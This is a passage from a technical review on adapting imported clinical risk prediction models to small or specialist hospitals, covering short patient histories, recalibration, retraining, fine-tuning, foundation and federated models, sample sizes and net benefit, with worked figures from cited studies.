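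General-purpose language models may also have trouble with long records. *ObGynLongBench* (2026) reports that as records got longer, the models made less accurate clinical decisions in obstetrics and gynaecology and made less use of the relevant evidence. However, the longer records came from different patients, who may have been harder cases. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite when they tested their system on shorter and longer versions of the same patients' records. Their system also split each record into chunks and passed a running summary from one chunk to the next, which may have helped.

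### Predictions that depend on the last hours

Sepsis and deterioration models rely mainly on vital signs and blood results from the current stay, so a short patient history should affect them less. ViEWS, which did well at Kitovu Hospital, uses no patient history.

Two experiments in acute care found little gain from longer patient histories, although neither concerns sepsis on ordinary wards. *FIR-LSTM* describes a model that predicts drug withdrawal symptoms in children in intensive care. Windows longer than eight hours all gave similar accuracy, and AUROC was 0.83 with both 24 and 48 hours. The developers chose 24 hours, partly because a 48-hour window would delay the first prediction until the child's third day. *Actionwave* (2026) tests models that use continuous signals from bedside monitors. On one set of intensive care data, extending the signal from 10 to 60 minutes raised the average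 AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.609. These models were not much better than chance, so the result is weak evidence.

Some acute models, including the Epic sepsis model and eCART, use patient history. Their developers could measure the effect of losing it by scoring patients with long records twice, once with the history deleted.

### Heart failure in Sweden

Dippel, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure*, studied 42,820 patients at six hospitals in one Swedish region. Their model uses at most the last 512 events before discharge from the stay in which doctors first diagnosed heart failure. It predicts death within a year and "clinical instability", which mostly means an unplanned readmission of at least 48 hours. In one experiment, they trained the model at four hospitals and tested it at a small and a medium-sized one.

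| Outcome within one year | AUROC, four training hospitals | AUROC, small hospital | AUROC, medium-sized hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.785 |
| Clinical instability | 0.666 | 0.661 | 0.667 |

The model lost almost no accuracy at the new hospitals, and it did better at the small hospital than models trained only on that hospital's patients. The best of those local models had an AUROC of 0.762 for death, although it was tested on a much smaller group.

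These results provide little evidence about short histories, because records at the small hospital were about as long as those at the training hospitals. The median patient had 148 recorded events at the small hospital and 149 at the training hospitals. The researchers also assigned each patient to the hospital that first diagnosed heart failure, so the record could include earlier stays at the other five hospitals. An independent hospital would not have records of those stays. The events that the model used covered only 27 days for the median patient, so a shorter record would have removed little history from its input.

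### Pancreatic cancer in Denmark and the United States

Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, trained a model on the sequence of hospital diagnoses of 6.2 million people in Denmark to predict pancreatic cancer within three years. When they applied it to the records of US military veterans, changing nothing except the translation of diagnosis codes, AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.710. A model of the same kind trained from scratch on the veterans' records reached 0.775.

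| | Denmark | US veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of record | 23 years | 12 years |
| Median number of diagnosis codes per patient | 22 | 188 |
| Share of men | 49.7% | 85.7% |
| General practice or primary care included | No | Yes |

The US records were about half as long but contained more than eight times as many codes. A typical Danish patient had about one code a year and a typical veteran about 16. The study can't separate the effect of shorter records from the effect of denser ones. Placido and colleagues also suggest that differences in when people seek care, how doctors and hospitals record and bill for it, and how veterans enter and leave the system contributed to the loss. Nobody shortened the Danish records to 12 years to measure how much of the loss shorter records alone would cause.

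Training on local data recovered 0.065 of the 0.169 that the model had lost. The remaining gap may be partly due to the smaller number of cancer cases, fewer than 4,000 compared with about 24,000 in Denmark. Some of the same researchers later trained a model entirely on veterans' records, with 19,426 cases. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (Zheng, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding prescriptions to the diagnoses significantly improved the model.

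### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to use the same fixed window of patient history, such as the last 12 months, at the development hospital and everywhere else. If only one of the readmission patient's three admissions was in the last year, the new hospital's records lack one relevant admission instead of three. Researchers have tested this remedy more than any other. Hardin and Reps recommend a 365-day window because it performed about as well as the whole record, and for kidney disease the whole record sometimes did worse in a new database. Dippel and colleagues limited one version of their heart failure model to the last year of records. Its AUROC for death was 0.799 at the small hospital, compared with 0.794 without the limit, and 0.778 at the medium-sized hospital, compared with 0.779.

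A fixed window doesn't help with patients who are new to the hospital, because the hospital has no records from their last 12 months or from the years before. In their main analysis, Hardin and Reps included only patients with at least a year of records.

Another remedy is to add the length of the record as a predictor, so that the model can distinguish ten years without an admission from a record that began yesterday. This corrects predictions for new patients on average, but not for each individual. If new patients have had an average of one admission elsewhere, the model would add about 0.3 to their log-odds. The patient with three admissions would then have a predicted risk of 12.1%, still well below 20%. The correction could also be wrong at another hospital, because new patients at a general hospital may be people who seldom need care, while those at a referral hospital are often very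 ill.

None of these studies tested record length as a predictor, but Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, developed a related tool. They used insurance claims to calculate what share of each patient's outpatient visits and hospital stays appeared in a Florida network's records. When the average of the two shares was above about 30%, the records alone gave nearly the same rates of 42 diagnoses and drugs as the records and claims combined. The researchers then trained a model to estimate from hospital data alone whether a patient was above that threshold. It had an AUROC of 0.77 and also worked in Louisiana, but it was initially biased against Hispanic patients, which the researchers had to correct. They designed the tool to help researchers select patients with good records, but a hospital could use it to mark predictions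 based on incomplete records.

Linking records across a region addresses the cause of the problem. Kar and colleagues linked 98.7% of records to claims, which more than tripled the number of heart attacks and strokes on record for patients with less complete data in the test network. They note that privacy rules and data agreements often prevent such links. Claims also tend to arrive too late for bedside predictions, so a hospital would need to exchange records directly with its neighbours. Kar and colleagues did not test whether an imported model becomes more accurate once a hospital has linked its records.

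Developers could also train a model on artificially shortened histories by making several copies of each patient's record and deleting everything before a random date in each copy, while keeping the true outcome. The model would then learn to rely less on distant events when the record is short. Placido and colleagues trained on partial records, but they removed the recent end and kept the beginning, whereas a referral hospital lacks the beginning. Raviez and colleagues shortened histories only for testing. Their model's AUROC was 0.04 lower with two years of records than with 18, but they did not train another model on two-year histories, so it is unclear how much of that loss training could recover and how much is due to information found only in the older records.

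## Adapting an imported model to a small or specialist hospital

Correct drug codes and linked records improve a model's input data. A hospital can also change the model itself or how staff use its output. Moving the alert threshold is the simplest change and needs almost no local data, while training a new model needs the most.

| Step | What the hospital estimates from its own data | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
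|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | At most one number | Too many or too few alerts | Wrong risks, poor ranking |
| Correct the intercept | One number | Risks that are all too high or all too low | Risks that are too extreme, poor ranking |
| Correct intercept and slope | Two numbers | Also risks that are too extreme or too close together | Poor ranking |
| Re-estimate some weights | One number per weight | Poor ranking caused by those weights | Poor ranking caused by missing information |
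| Fine-tune | Every weight, starting from the imported values | Poor ranking caused by many weights at once | Missing information |
| Train a new model | Every weight, from scratch | Also a poor choice of predictors | A shortage of local cases |

*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* recommends measuring a model's local performance before updating it.

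### Correcting the threshold, intercept and slope

A hospital can set a threshold without outcome data if it only needs to keep the workload manageable. It can run the model silently for a month and pick the score that would have produced, say, three alerts a day. Choosing a threshold that catches 60% of cases is harder. If a threshold catches 12 of a hospital's first 20 cases, it could catch anywhere from about 39% to 78% of cases in the long run.

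Correcting the intercept adds the same number to every patient's linear predictor, as Faisal and colleagues did with BHOM in Lincolnshire, and that number can be large. In *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017) updated a model that estimates whether a man's prostate cancer is indolent (unlikely to harm him). Of the 409 men in the development data, 20% had indolent cancer, compared with 49% of 278 men in a Rotterdam screening programme. The correction was 2.58, which multiplies the predicted odds by about 13. The ratio of the odds of indolent cancer in the two groups would have given a factor of only about 4.

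A model doesn't always need a new intercept when the outcome is more or less common than in the development data. The same researchers tested a model of death within six months of a brain injury. Mortality was 24% in the development data and 34% in a European survey of 822 patients, but the intercept was almost exactly right for the survey because the predictors already accounted for the higher mortality. The calibration slope was 1.25, however, so the predicted risks were too close together.

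Correcting the slope as well takes two numbers, a and b:

new linear predictor = a + b × old linear predictor

With a recalibration intercept of a = −0.8 and a slope of b = 0.6, a predicted risk of 73% (a linear predictor of 1) becomes 45%, and a predicted risk of 4.7% (a linear predictor of −3) becomes 6.9%. As long as b is positive, the patients stay in the same order and the AUROC does not change.

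Isotonic regression is a more flexible correction that fits a rising step function instead of a straight line. It could correct uneven errors like BHOM's in Lincolnshire, but each step needs enough patients, and Lincolnshire had only 66 at the highest predicted risks.

A very small sample can be too small to estimate even one or two numbers. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) describes simulated recalibration with 100 or 500 local patients. An attempt counted as a failure if the sample contained only patients with the outcome or only patients without it. At a prevalence of 0.9%, a sample of 100 patients has a 40% chance of containing no cases, compared with about 1% for a sample of 500.

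### Errors that recalibration leaves in place

Recalibration gives the same new risk to all patients with the same original prediction. Suppose a sepsis model at a cancer hospital predicts a 20% risk for two groups of equal size. Patients in one group have low white cell counts from chemotherapy, and their true risk is 5%. Patients in the other have a fever after surgery, and their true risk is 35%. The average true risk is 20%, so the calibration looks perfect and recalibration would change nothing.

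*One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this limit mathematically for any type of model. If the predicted risks are wrong by a constant or a slope, correcting those two numbers is enough. A curved error needs a flexible correction such as isotonic regression. If the error depends on the patient's characteristics, as in the cancer hospital, only retraining or additional information can repair it. According to the paper, a hospital must also check an updated model on new patients, because the errors that the update corrected automatically disappear on the patients used for the update.

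### Re-estimating the weights

Re-estimating the weights can improve the ranking, but each re-estimated weight adds to the risk of overfitting. When Vergouwe and colleagues re-estimated all seven weights of the prostate model on the 278 men, the weight for one tumour grade went from −0.05 to −1.74, and the weight for another changed sign, from −0.30 to 0.37. The AUROC, corrected for overfitting, stayed at 0.75. The calibration slope expected in new patients fell to 0.86, and to 0.76 when the researchers used only 100 men. Correcting the intercept alone had left the slope at 1.01.

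One proposed method uses a sequence of tests to choose how much to update a model. It compares the fully re-estimated model with the original, then with the intercept-corrected model, and finally with the model whose intercept and slope are both corrected. At each step, it keeps the simpler model and stops unless the re-estimated one fits clearly better. For the prostate model, the tests selected the intercept correction. For the brain injury model, with 281 deaths, they selected full re-estimation, although this raised the AUROC only from 0.84 to 0.85. In most smaller samples of the same patients, they selected the original model or recalibration.

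Shrinkage moves each weight only part of the way from its original value to its re-estimated one. A common rule for the fraction is (χ² − k) / χ², where χ² measures how much better the re-estimated model fits and k is the number of extra weights. In the prostate example χ² was 7.3 and k was 7, so the weights would move only 4% of the way. In the brain injury example k was also 7 but χ² was 18, so they would move 61% of the way.

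Larger experiments also favour small updates. In *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models* (2004), Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues updated a model that predicts death after a heart attack, using samples of 200 patients (14 deaths) to 10,000 (700 deaths). They concluded that extensive re-estimation is worth attempting only with relatively large samples and with shrinkage. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* examined repeated updates over time and found that re-estimating the weights never did better than recalibration and often needed much more data to do as well.

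A specialist hospital has a reason to re-estimate only a few of an imported model's weights. A cancer hospital, for instance, could re-estimate just those for white cell and platelet counts, which chemotherapy affects. It would then estimate two parameters besides the intercept and slope, instead of dozens.

This advice concerns regression models. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 70 guidance papers and found no updating methods for more complex models such as deep neural networks.

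### Retraining a Dutch intensive care model

Pacmed Critical is a commercial model that estimates the risk that a patient leaving intensive care will die or return there within seven days. Its developers trained it on 15,753 admissions at a university hospital in Amsterdam, where its AUROC was 0.78. De Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU*, tested it at Leiden University Medical Center, which had 10,052 admissions and 577 such deaths or readmissions between 2011 and 2019. Both hospitals are tertiary centres with similar patients.

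| Model, tested on 2018–2019 admissions in Leiden | AUROC | Calibration slope after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam model | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Retrained on Leiden data, 2011–2015 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Retrained on Leiden data, 2011–2017 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Retrained on all Leiden data, cross-validated | 0.79 | 0.99 |

Recalibration alone gave the Amsterdam model a perfect calibration slope but left its AUROC at 0.72. Retraining raised the AUROC, but the retrained models also needed recalibration because their predicted risks were too extreme. At a 10% threshold, net benefit was about 0.015 for the retrained model and 0.01 for the recalibrated Amsterdam model, which is equivalent to finding about five more patients with an event per 1,000 discharges without any extra false alarms.

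The gain may not come from the new weights alone, because the Leiden team also added predictors, including the patient's specialty and more measures of severity. The study does not separate the two effects.

Retraining also helped some patients much more than others. Surgical patients made up 79% of admissions, and the final model's AUROC for them was 0.79. For internal medicine patients it was 0.62, with a wide confidence interval (0.44 to 0.79) because that group had only 588 admissions and 45 events. A specialist hospital whose patients resemble such a minority could not count on a model retrained at a nearby general hospital.

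*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* reports that three Dutch hospitals now use Pacmed Critical in routine care, each with a version trained on its own data. It adds that local training is slow and expensive, and that hospitals with little data may struggle to reach good performance.

*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compares local and imported models on data from two hospitals' intensive care units. Here too, the local models did better, on all three prediction tasks. When models that predicted death were trained at one hospital and tested at the other, their AUROC fell by 0.065 to 0.115, with the smallest drop for logistic regression and the largest for a neural network.

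### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues to train an existing model on local data, so each weight starts from its imported value instead of a random one. This usually needs fewer local patients than training from scratch, but it can't supply information missing from the local records.

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, tested a language model that predicts readmission from admission notes at four New York hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.746 at the largest hospital and 0.512 at the smallest, barely better than chance. Recalibrating the model at the smallest hospital could at best give nearly every patient the hospital's average risk, which would not help staff decide whom to phone after discharge.

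Local fine-tuning raised the smallest hospital's AUROC to 0.572, and adding similar notes from the other hospitals did not help. The preprint does not name the hospitals, so readers cannot tell whether the weak performance came from the hospital's size, its kind of patients or the way its doctors write notes. At this AUROC, the model is still too weak to guide care, because it correctly ranks only about 57 of every 100 pairs made up of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not.

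Results from intensive care are much better. Jang, Yoon and Lee (2025), in *PULSE-ICU*, pretrained a model on 57,726 intensive care stays in Boston by hiding some recorded events and values and training the model to fill them in. They then trained it to predict 18 outcomes, including death and length of stay. On three outside intensive care datasets, its average AUROC was about 0.65 without local training. Fine-tuning raised it by 0.20 to 0.25.

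In the Swiss collection, HiRID, fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled stays, or about 315, gave AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.86. A small hospital may be able to collect 315 encounters, but at a prevalence of 0.9% they would include about three cases.

The benefit of pretraining also depends on how much local data there is:

| Prediction of death in intensive care | HiRID (31,517 stays) | eICU (127,549 stays) |
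|---|---|---|
| PULSE-ICU after fine-tuning | 0.927 | 0.864 |
| Gradient boosting trained locally | 0.844 | 0.857 |
| Logistic regression trained locally | 0.840 | 0.848 |

PULSE-ICU's lead over gradient boosting was 0.083 on HiRID and 0.007 on the larger eICU. The comparison is approximate because Jang and colleagues took the other models' figures from earlier studies, which may have selected patients differently. They also found that, on every dataset except eICU, PULSE-ICU fine-tuned on 30% of the local data did better than the same design trained from scratch on all of it. These results don't show how the model would perform on an ordinary ward or in a hospital without intensive care.

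### Models that need few or no local examples

RAVEN, a model from New York University, predicts everything that will appear in a patient's record at the next visit. Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues trained it on about 900,000 patients (*Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction*, 2026). They then applied it to Stanford records, without any local training, to predict which patients would receive a first diagnosis of each of six diseases within a year of leaving hospital. Because the two hospitals code their records differently, RAVEN could use only 25% of the rows in the Stanford data.

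| New diagnosis within a year | Best version of RAVEN, no local training | Best model trained on all Stanford examples |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 0.705 | 0.718 |
| Lupus | 0.763 | 0.793 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.786 | 0.885 |
| Coeliac disease | 0.672 | 0.758 |

For lupus and high blood pressure, RAVEN also did better than all four local methods when those were trained on up to 128 patients with the disease and 128 without it. But the table's figures for RAVEN come from the best of three versions for each disease. For coeliac disease, the three versions scored 0.672, 0.604 and 0.572. A hospital without local outcome data could not know which version to choose. The results for lupus and coeliac disease are also based on only 20 and 21 cases, respectively.

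RAVEN's raw scores were poorly calibrated even at its own hospital. Correcting the intercept and slope reduced the average calibration error for two-year predictions from 0.013 to 0.001 and left the AUROC unchanged. The correction used outcomes from New York, so another hospital would need its own outcomes to get trustworthy risk estimates, even though the model can rank patients without local examples.

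Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, trained EHR-FM on a larger and more varied collection of records, from more than 5 million patients in Taiwan and the United States, after translating their diagnosis, drug and test codes into one shared set. They tested it on the same six Stanford diagnoses, using between 1 and 128 local patients with each disease and an equal number without it. It did better at nearly every sample size than a model that other researchers had pretrained on 2.57 million of Stanford's own patients.

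A model trained on equal numbers of patients with and without a disease predicts risks as if half of all patients had the disease, so the hospital must correct the model's intercept for the true prevalence before using the predictions. At a prevalence of 0.9%, the hospital would also need about 14,000 encounters to collect 128 cases.

The Stanford patients came from a large academic health system, as did the Toronto children on whom Guo and colleagues tested an imported model. PULSE-ICU's target hospitals all had intensive care units. These studies show that pretrained models can adapt to unfamiliar codes and patients, but they provide little evidence of how well the models would adapt to a hospital with 15 beds and few laboratory results.

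### Pooled and federated training

Hospitals with too few cases can train a model together. In pooled training, they copy their records into one database. In federated training, the records stay where they are. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends only the changed weights to a central server. The server averages the weights and returns the result, and the cycle repeats many times. The usual average gives each hospital influence in proportion to its number of patients:

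shared weight = sum over hospitals of (hospital's patients / all patients) × hospital's weight

A hospital that contributes 1,000 of the 100,000 patients used to train a model has 1% of the influence on it. The hospital gets a model built on far more cases than its own, but the model mainly fits the larger hospitals' patients.

*Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm* (2026) summarises earlier federated studies of hospital records. Across 31 US hospitals with intensive care, federated models predicted death in hospital and long stays nearly as well as models trained on pooled data. At five hospitals in one health system, federated models predicted death from COVID-19 better than models each hospital trained alone. In a study of 314 hospitals, extra privacy protection and compressed messages lowered AUROC only moderately.

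Some results suggest that small hospitals gain the most, but the evidence is weak. *Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) reports a simulation with four small sets of heart patients. Accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points at the site with 98 patients, 9.5 points at the site with 160, and 3.8 points at the site with 242. If the researchers tested on a fifth of the patients, the smallest site tested on only about 20, and a different prediction for one patient would change its accuracy by about five points.

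*Improving Early Sepsis Onset Prediction Through Federated Learning* (2025) shows a possible drawback of federated models for specialised intensive care units. The federated model had a higher AUROC than the local model in every unit, with 0.806 overall. On average, it also detected twice as many cases that the local model missed as the local model detected that it missed. The federated model lacked this second advantage in only one unit, labelled TSICU, which is usually short for trauma and surgical intensive care unit.

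Pooling also helps less once a hospital has enough data of its own. Sun and colleagues pretrained EHR-FM on different mixtures of data, keeping the total amount the same, and tested it on 11 diseases in US patients. The average AUROC was 0.884 without pretraining, 0.898 with Taiwanese data only, 0.910 with US data only and 0.912 with both. For kidney cancer, adding the Taiwanese data lowered the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.838.

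For a small hospital, the more useful comparison is between a shared model and a purely local one. The Swedish heart failure study is encouraging because the shared model beat the local ones at the small hospital. A sensible approach is to rank patients with the shared model and correct the intercept locally, since averaging the weights does not adjust the predicted risks to any one hospital's baseline.

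### How long a small hospital has to wait

The choice among these steps depends mainly on how many cases a hospital has. In *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies* (2005), Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues suggested a minimum of 100 cases for testing a model. That minimum is also a useful guide for updating one. At a prevalence of 0.9%, a hospital needs about 11,100 encounters to collect 100 cases.

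| Encounters a year, including emergency visits | Time to 100 cases at 0.9% prevalence | Time to 100 cases at 0.3% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 11 months | 2.8 years |
| 5,000 | 2.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 2,000 | 5.6 years | 17 years |

The first row is close to the average of the two critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study. Dutta and colleagues measured the two prevalences there, one under the Sepsis-3 definition and the other under the stricter surveillance definition.

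A hospital can correct an imported model's intercept long before it has 100 cases. The baseline odds are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction with 25 cases, and about 1.2 with 100. After 25 cases, it is therefore worth correcting a model whose odds are wrong by a factor of 4, but not one whose odds are wrong by a factor of 1.3.

A new model needs far more cases. The minimum number per weight depends on the outcome and the predictors, and is about 5 for a diagnostic model of Chagas disease and about 23 for a model of recurrent blood clots. A model with 20 weights would need between 100 and 460 cases, or between 2 and 10 years of data at a hospital with 5,000 encounters a year. According to *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025), the usual calculations aim for good average performance, and a single model built on the recommended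 number of patients can perform much worse. Medical practice may also change while the hospital collects cases, so the oldest ones may no longer be typical.

Researchers disagree about whether updating an imported model is worthwhile. Ning, Volovici and colleagues (2023), in *A roadmap to fair and trustworthy prediction model validation in healthcare*, recommend using the methods of a good existing model to train a new one on local data. Their example is a German score that predicts whether a patient's heart will start beating again after a cardiac arrest. The heart restarted in 43.8% of German cases but 8.2% of cases in a group of Asian countries, so researchers had to correct the score's constant for the Asian cases. A new score developed on the Asian data later did better, partly because the two registries had classified the place of the arrest differently.

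Binuya and colleagues found the opposite consensus in the guidance they reviewed, which holds that developing a new model when a reasonable one exists wastes what earlier studies learned and often produces an overfitted model. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ning and colleagues had a registry covering several countries. A large cancer centre with hundreds of events a year could follow their advice, but a hospital with 2,000 encounters a year, about 18 of them sepsis cases, would have too few events to do so.

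Every step beyond setting a threshold based on workload also requires accurate outcome records, so a hospital without intensive care would first have to stop recording transferred patients as having stayed well.

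## Deciding whether an imported model is useful at a given hospital

After correcting an imported model, a hospital still has to decide whether to use it. Net benefit, which weighs missed cases against false alarms, helps with that decision and allows a direct comparison with the warning score nurses already use.

### Net benefit

The calculation starts with a judgement by clinicians about how high a patient's risk must be before they would act. Suppose the action is a bedside check for sepsis, and staff think it worthwhile for any patient with a risk of at least 5%. They accept 19 unnecessary checks for each case they find, so a false alarm costs 1/19 of what a detected case is worth. For a risk threshold t, this weight is t / (1 − t), and

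net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

The table below applies the formula to the earlier example of a model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 88%.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 3.9% | Prevalence 0.9%, same alert threshold | Prevalence 0.9%, higher alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 33% |
| Specificity | 88% | 88% | 97% |
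| True positives | 23.4 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| False positives | 115.3 | 118.9 | 29.7 |
| False positives divided by 19 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Net benefit | 17.3 | −0.9 | 1.4 |

A net benefit of 17 per 1,000 is equivalent to finding 17 patients with sepsis per 1,000 with no false alarms. At the low-prevalence hospital, the same alert threshold does slightly more harm than good, so the hospital would be better off with no model. Net benefit is positive exactly when PPV is higher than t, and PPV there is 4.3%, which is below t.

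Raising the alert threshold makes the model useful again, but only slightly. A hospital with 5,000 encounters a year would gain the equivalent of about seven detected cases a year. The figures in the last column assume that the scores follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without sepsis.

The net benefit is negative because the hospital adopted an alert threshold from a place where the same score meant a higher risk. If the predicted risks were correct and the hospital set the alert at a predicted risk of 5%, every flagged patient would have a risk of at least 5%, and the expected net benefit could not be negative. Correcting the intercept can therefore make the model more useful even though it does not change the AUROC.

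Riley and colleagues advise choosing the risk threshold before the analysis, in discussion with clinicians and patients. Because people disagree about the right value, they recommend a decision curve, which plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. The curve also shows the net benefit of acting on everybody and of acting on nobody, which is zero. When the outcome is rare, a model has to do better than acting on nobody, because acting on everybody can have a negative net benefit. At a prevalence of 0.9% and a threshold of 5%, checking every patient would have a net benefit of −43 per 1,000.

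Two examples show why calibration and usefulness can differ. A model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, tested on 38,642 patients, greatly overestimated the highest risks and had a calibration slope of 0.72. It was still better than treating everybody or nobody at every treatment threshold below 44%, because most of its errors were at risks above the range where doctors make decisions. A model of breast cancer recurrence had a calibration slope close to 1 but was no better than treating everybody at thresholds below 38%. About half of those patients had a recurrence within five years, so treating everybody was hard to improve on.

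### How many cases a check needs

The precision of a local check depends mainly on how many patients have the outcome. At the two critical access hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC widened from 0.86–0.92 with the 102 Sepsis-3 cases to 0.82–0.94 with the 31 cases under the stricter definition, although the number of encounters was the same.

| Cases | Encounters needed at 0.9% prevalence | AUROC of 0.89 | Sensitivity of 60% | Observed-to-expected ratio |
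|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 3,400 | ± 0.06 | ± 17 points | Within a factor of 1.4 |
| 102 | 11,300 | ± 0.03 | ± 10 points | Within a factor of 1.2 |
| 400 | 44,400 | ± 0.015 | ± 5 points | Within a factor of 1.1 |

Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases. The older rule of thumb of 100 to 200 cases corresponds roughly to the middle row of the table. Riley and colleagues instead ask for a sample large enough to estimate performance precisely, and give the calculation in a companion paper. The hospital first decides how precise each measure must be, then calculates how many patients it needs. A hospital that would reject a model with a sensitivity of 50% but accept one with 60% needs the number of cases in the bottom row, not the middle one.

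Net benefit is even harder to estimate. With 100 cases in 11,100 encounters and the higher alert threshold, the model would flag about 33 of the patients with sepsis. By chance alone, the measured net benefit could fall anywhere between about 0.4 and 2.4 per 1,000. A hospital with 5,000 encounters a year would need more than two years of data to learn that using the model is probably better than not using it.

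A small sample can still reveal a major failure, such as a broken link to the laboratory system. If a model ranked patients no better than chance, 31 cases would nearly always give an AUROC between 0.4 and 0.6, far below the 0.89 the hospital had expected.

### Comparison with simpler scores

Without the model, most hospitals would use a warning score such as NEWS. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. In 4.6% of stays, the patient died on a ward or moved from a ward to intensive care. To compare the scores fairly, the researchers set each one's alert threshold to match the specificity of a NEWS score of 7. The last column of the table applies the net benefit formula to their counts, with a 5% risk threshold for action.

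| Score | AUROC, event within 24 hours | Stays with an alert | Events with an earlier alert | Median warning time | Net benefit per 1,000 stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCARTv5 | 0.895 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 11 hours | 30 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 13.9% | 65.4% | 6 hours | 24 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 8 hours | 25 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 8.0% | 47.5% | 0 hours | 19 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 1 hour | 20 |
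| MEWS | 0.757 | 16.7% | 64.9% | 5 hours | 23 |

eCARTv5 was clearly the best, but NEWS did better than two commercial models, the Rothman Index and the Epic index. A lower alert threshold raises the Epic index's net benefit to 22, still below 24 for NEWS at its own lower threshold. NEWS had a higher AUROC than the Epic index at all seven hospitals. The gap was widest (0.784 against 0.727) at one of the two smallest, where the median patient was 73 years old. A small hospital with elderly patients therefore has good reason to ask for this comparison before it replaces NEWS with the Epic index.

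The net benefit figures overstate the usefulness of all six scores, because an alert counted as correct even if it came days before the event. The research team included developers of eCART and lists AgileMD, the company that sells it, among its affiliations. This is a reason to be cautious about eCART's lead, but it doesn't affect the comparison between NEWS and the Epic index.

*Complex models, marginal benefits*, a Danish study of 2.16 million admissions to 15 hospitals, casts more doubt on the value of complex models. It compares NEWS, as a predictor of death within 24 hours, with a gradient boosting model that also uses age, laboratory results and medical history. The AUROC was 0.932 for the complex model and 0.902 for NEWS, but the largest difference in net benefit was 1.8 correctly identified deaths per 10,000 patients. At a hospital with 1,000 admissions a year, that is one extra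 death identified every five or six years. The complex model was developed on Danish data, so an imported one would probably add even less.

*AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results by risk level from the published version in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Among patients with a NEWS score of 0 to 4, the complex model correctly identified at most 0.9 more deaths per 10,000 than NEWS. Among those with a score of 7 or more, it identified 78.1 more. A version of NEWS without blood pressure and temperature identified 0.1 fewer deaths per 10,000 than full NEWS in the low-risk group and 60.2 fewer in the high-risk group, so a hospital that shortens its observations should do so only for patients who look well.

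In the Yale study, eCART was ahead of NEWS by about 50 per 10,000 stays, far more than the Danish gain. But most of the Yale events were moves to intensive care, which are much more common than death within a day, whereas the Danish figure covers only deaths. The Yale outcome is closer to what a hospital needs if it wants an early prompt to call an ambulance. Neither study includes a hospital known to have no intensive care unit.

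### SepsisWatch in Ohio

SepsisWatch is a neural network that Duke University Hospital in North Carolina trained on its patients from 2014 and 2015. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues applied it to 205,005 encounters in 2020 and 2021 at the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Two of the departments are not attached to a hospital.

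| Emergency department | Encounters | AUROC | AUPRC | Sensitivity at a PPV of 20% | PPV at a sensitivity of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City Hospital | 121,131 | 0.919 | 0.252 | 76.2% | 23.9% |
| Barberton hospital | 48,244 | 0.906 | 0.248 | 70.9% | 23.1% |
| Wadsworth (standalone) | 12,737 | 0.928 | 0.216 | 61.2% | 20.1% |
| Green (standalone) | 22,893 | 0.960 | 0.177 | 27.0% | 16.3% |

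The model performed well outside Duke, where its AUROC had been 0.88 in internal validation and 0.94 on later patients. At a sensitivity of 60%, PPV was well above 5% at every site, so net benefit would be positive for staff who act at 5% risk. The Green department had the highest AUROC but the lowest AUPRC. For one in five alerts to be correct there, the model would have to miss nearly three-quarters of cases.

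Of the sites in this study, the standalone departments most resemble a small hospital that sends its sickest patients elsewhere. The researchers assigned each encounter to the department where it began, even if the patient later moved to one of the system's hospitals. They could therefore still count outcomes that occurred after a transfer, which an independent hospital can lose track of.

The team made sepsis easier to predict by leaving out patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and by requiring a blood culture order in its definition of sepsis. Doctors order blood cultures only after suspecting an infection. At 60% sensitivity, the average warning came between 3.4 and 4.9 hours before the patient met the criteria, but the doctor may already have begun to act in that time.

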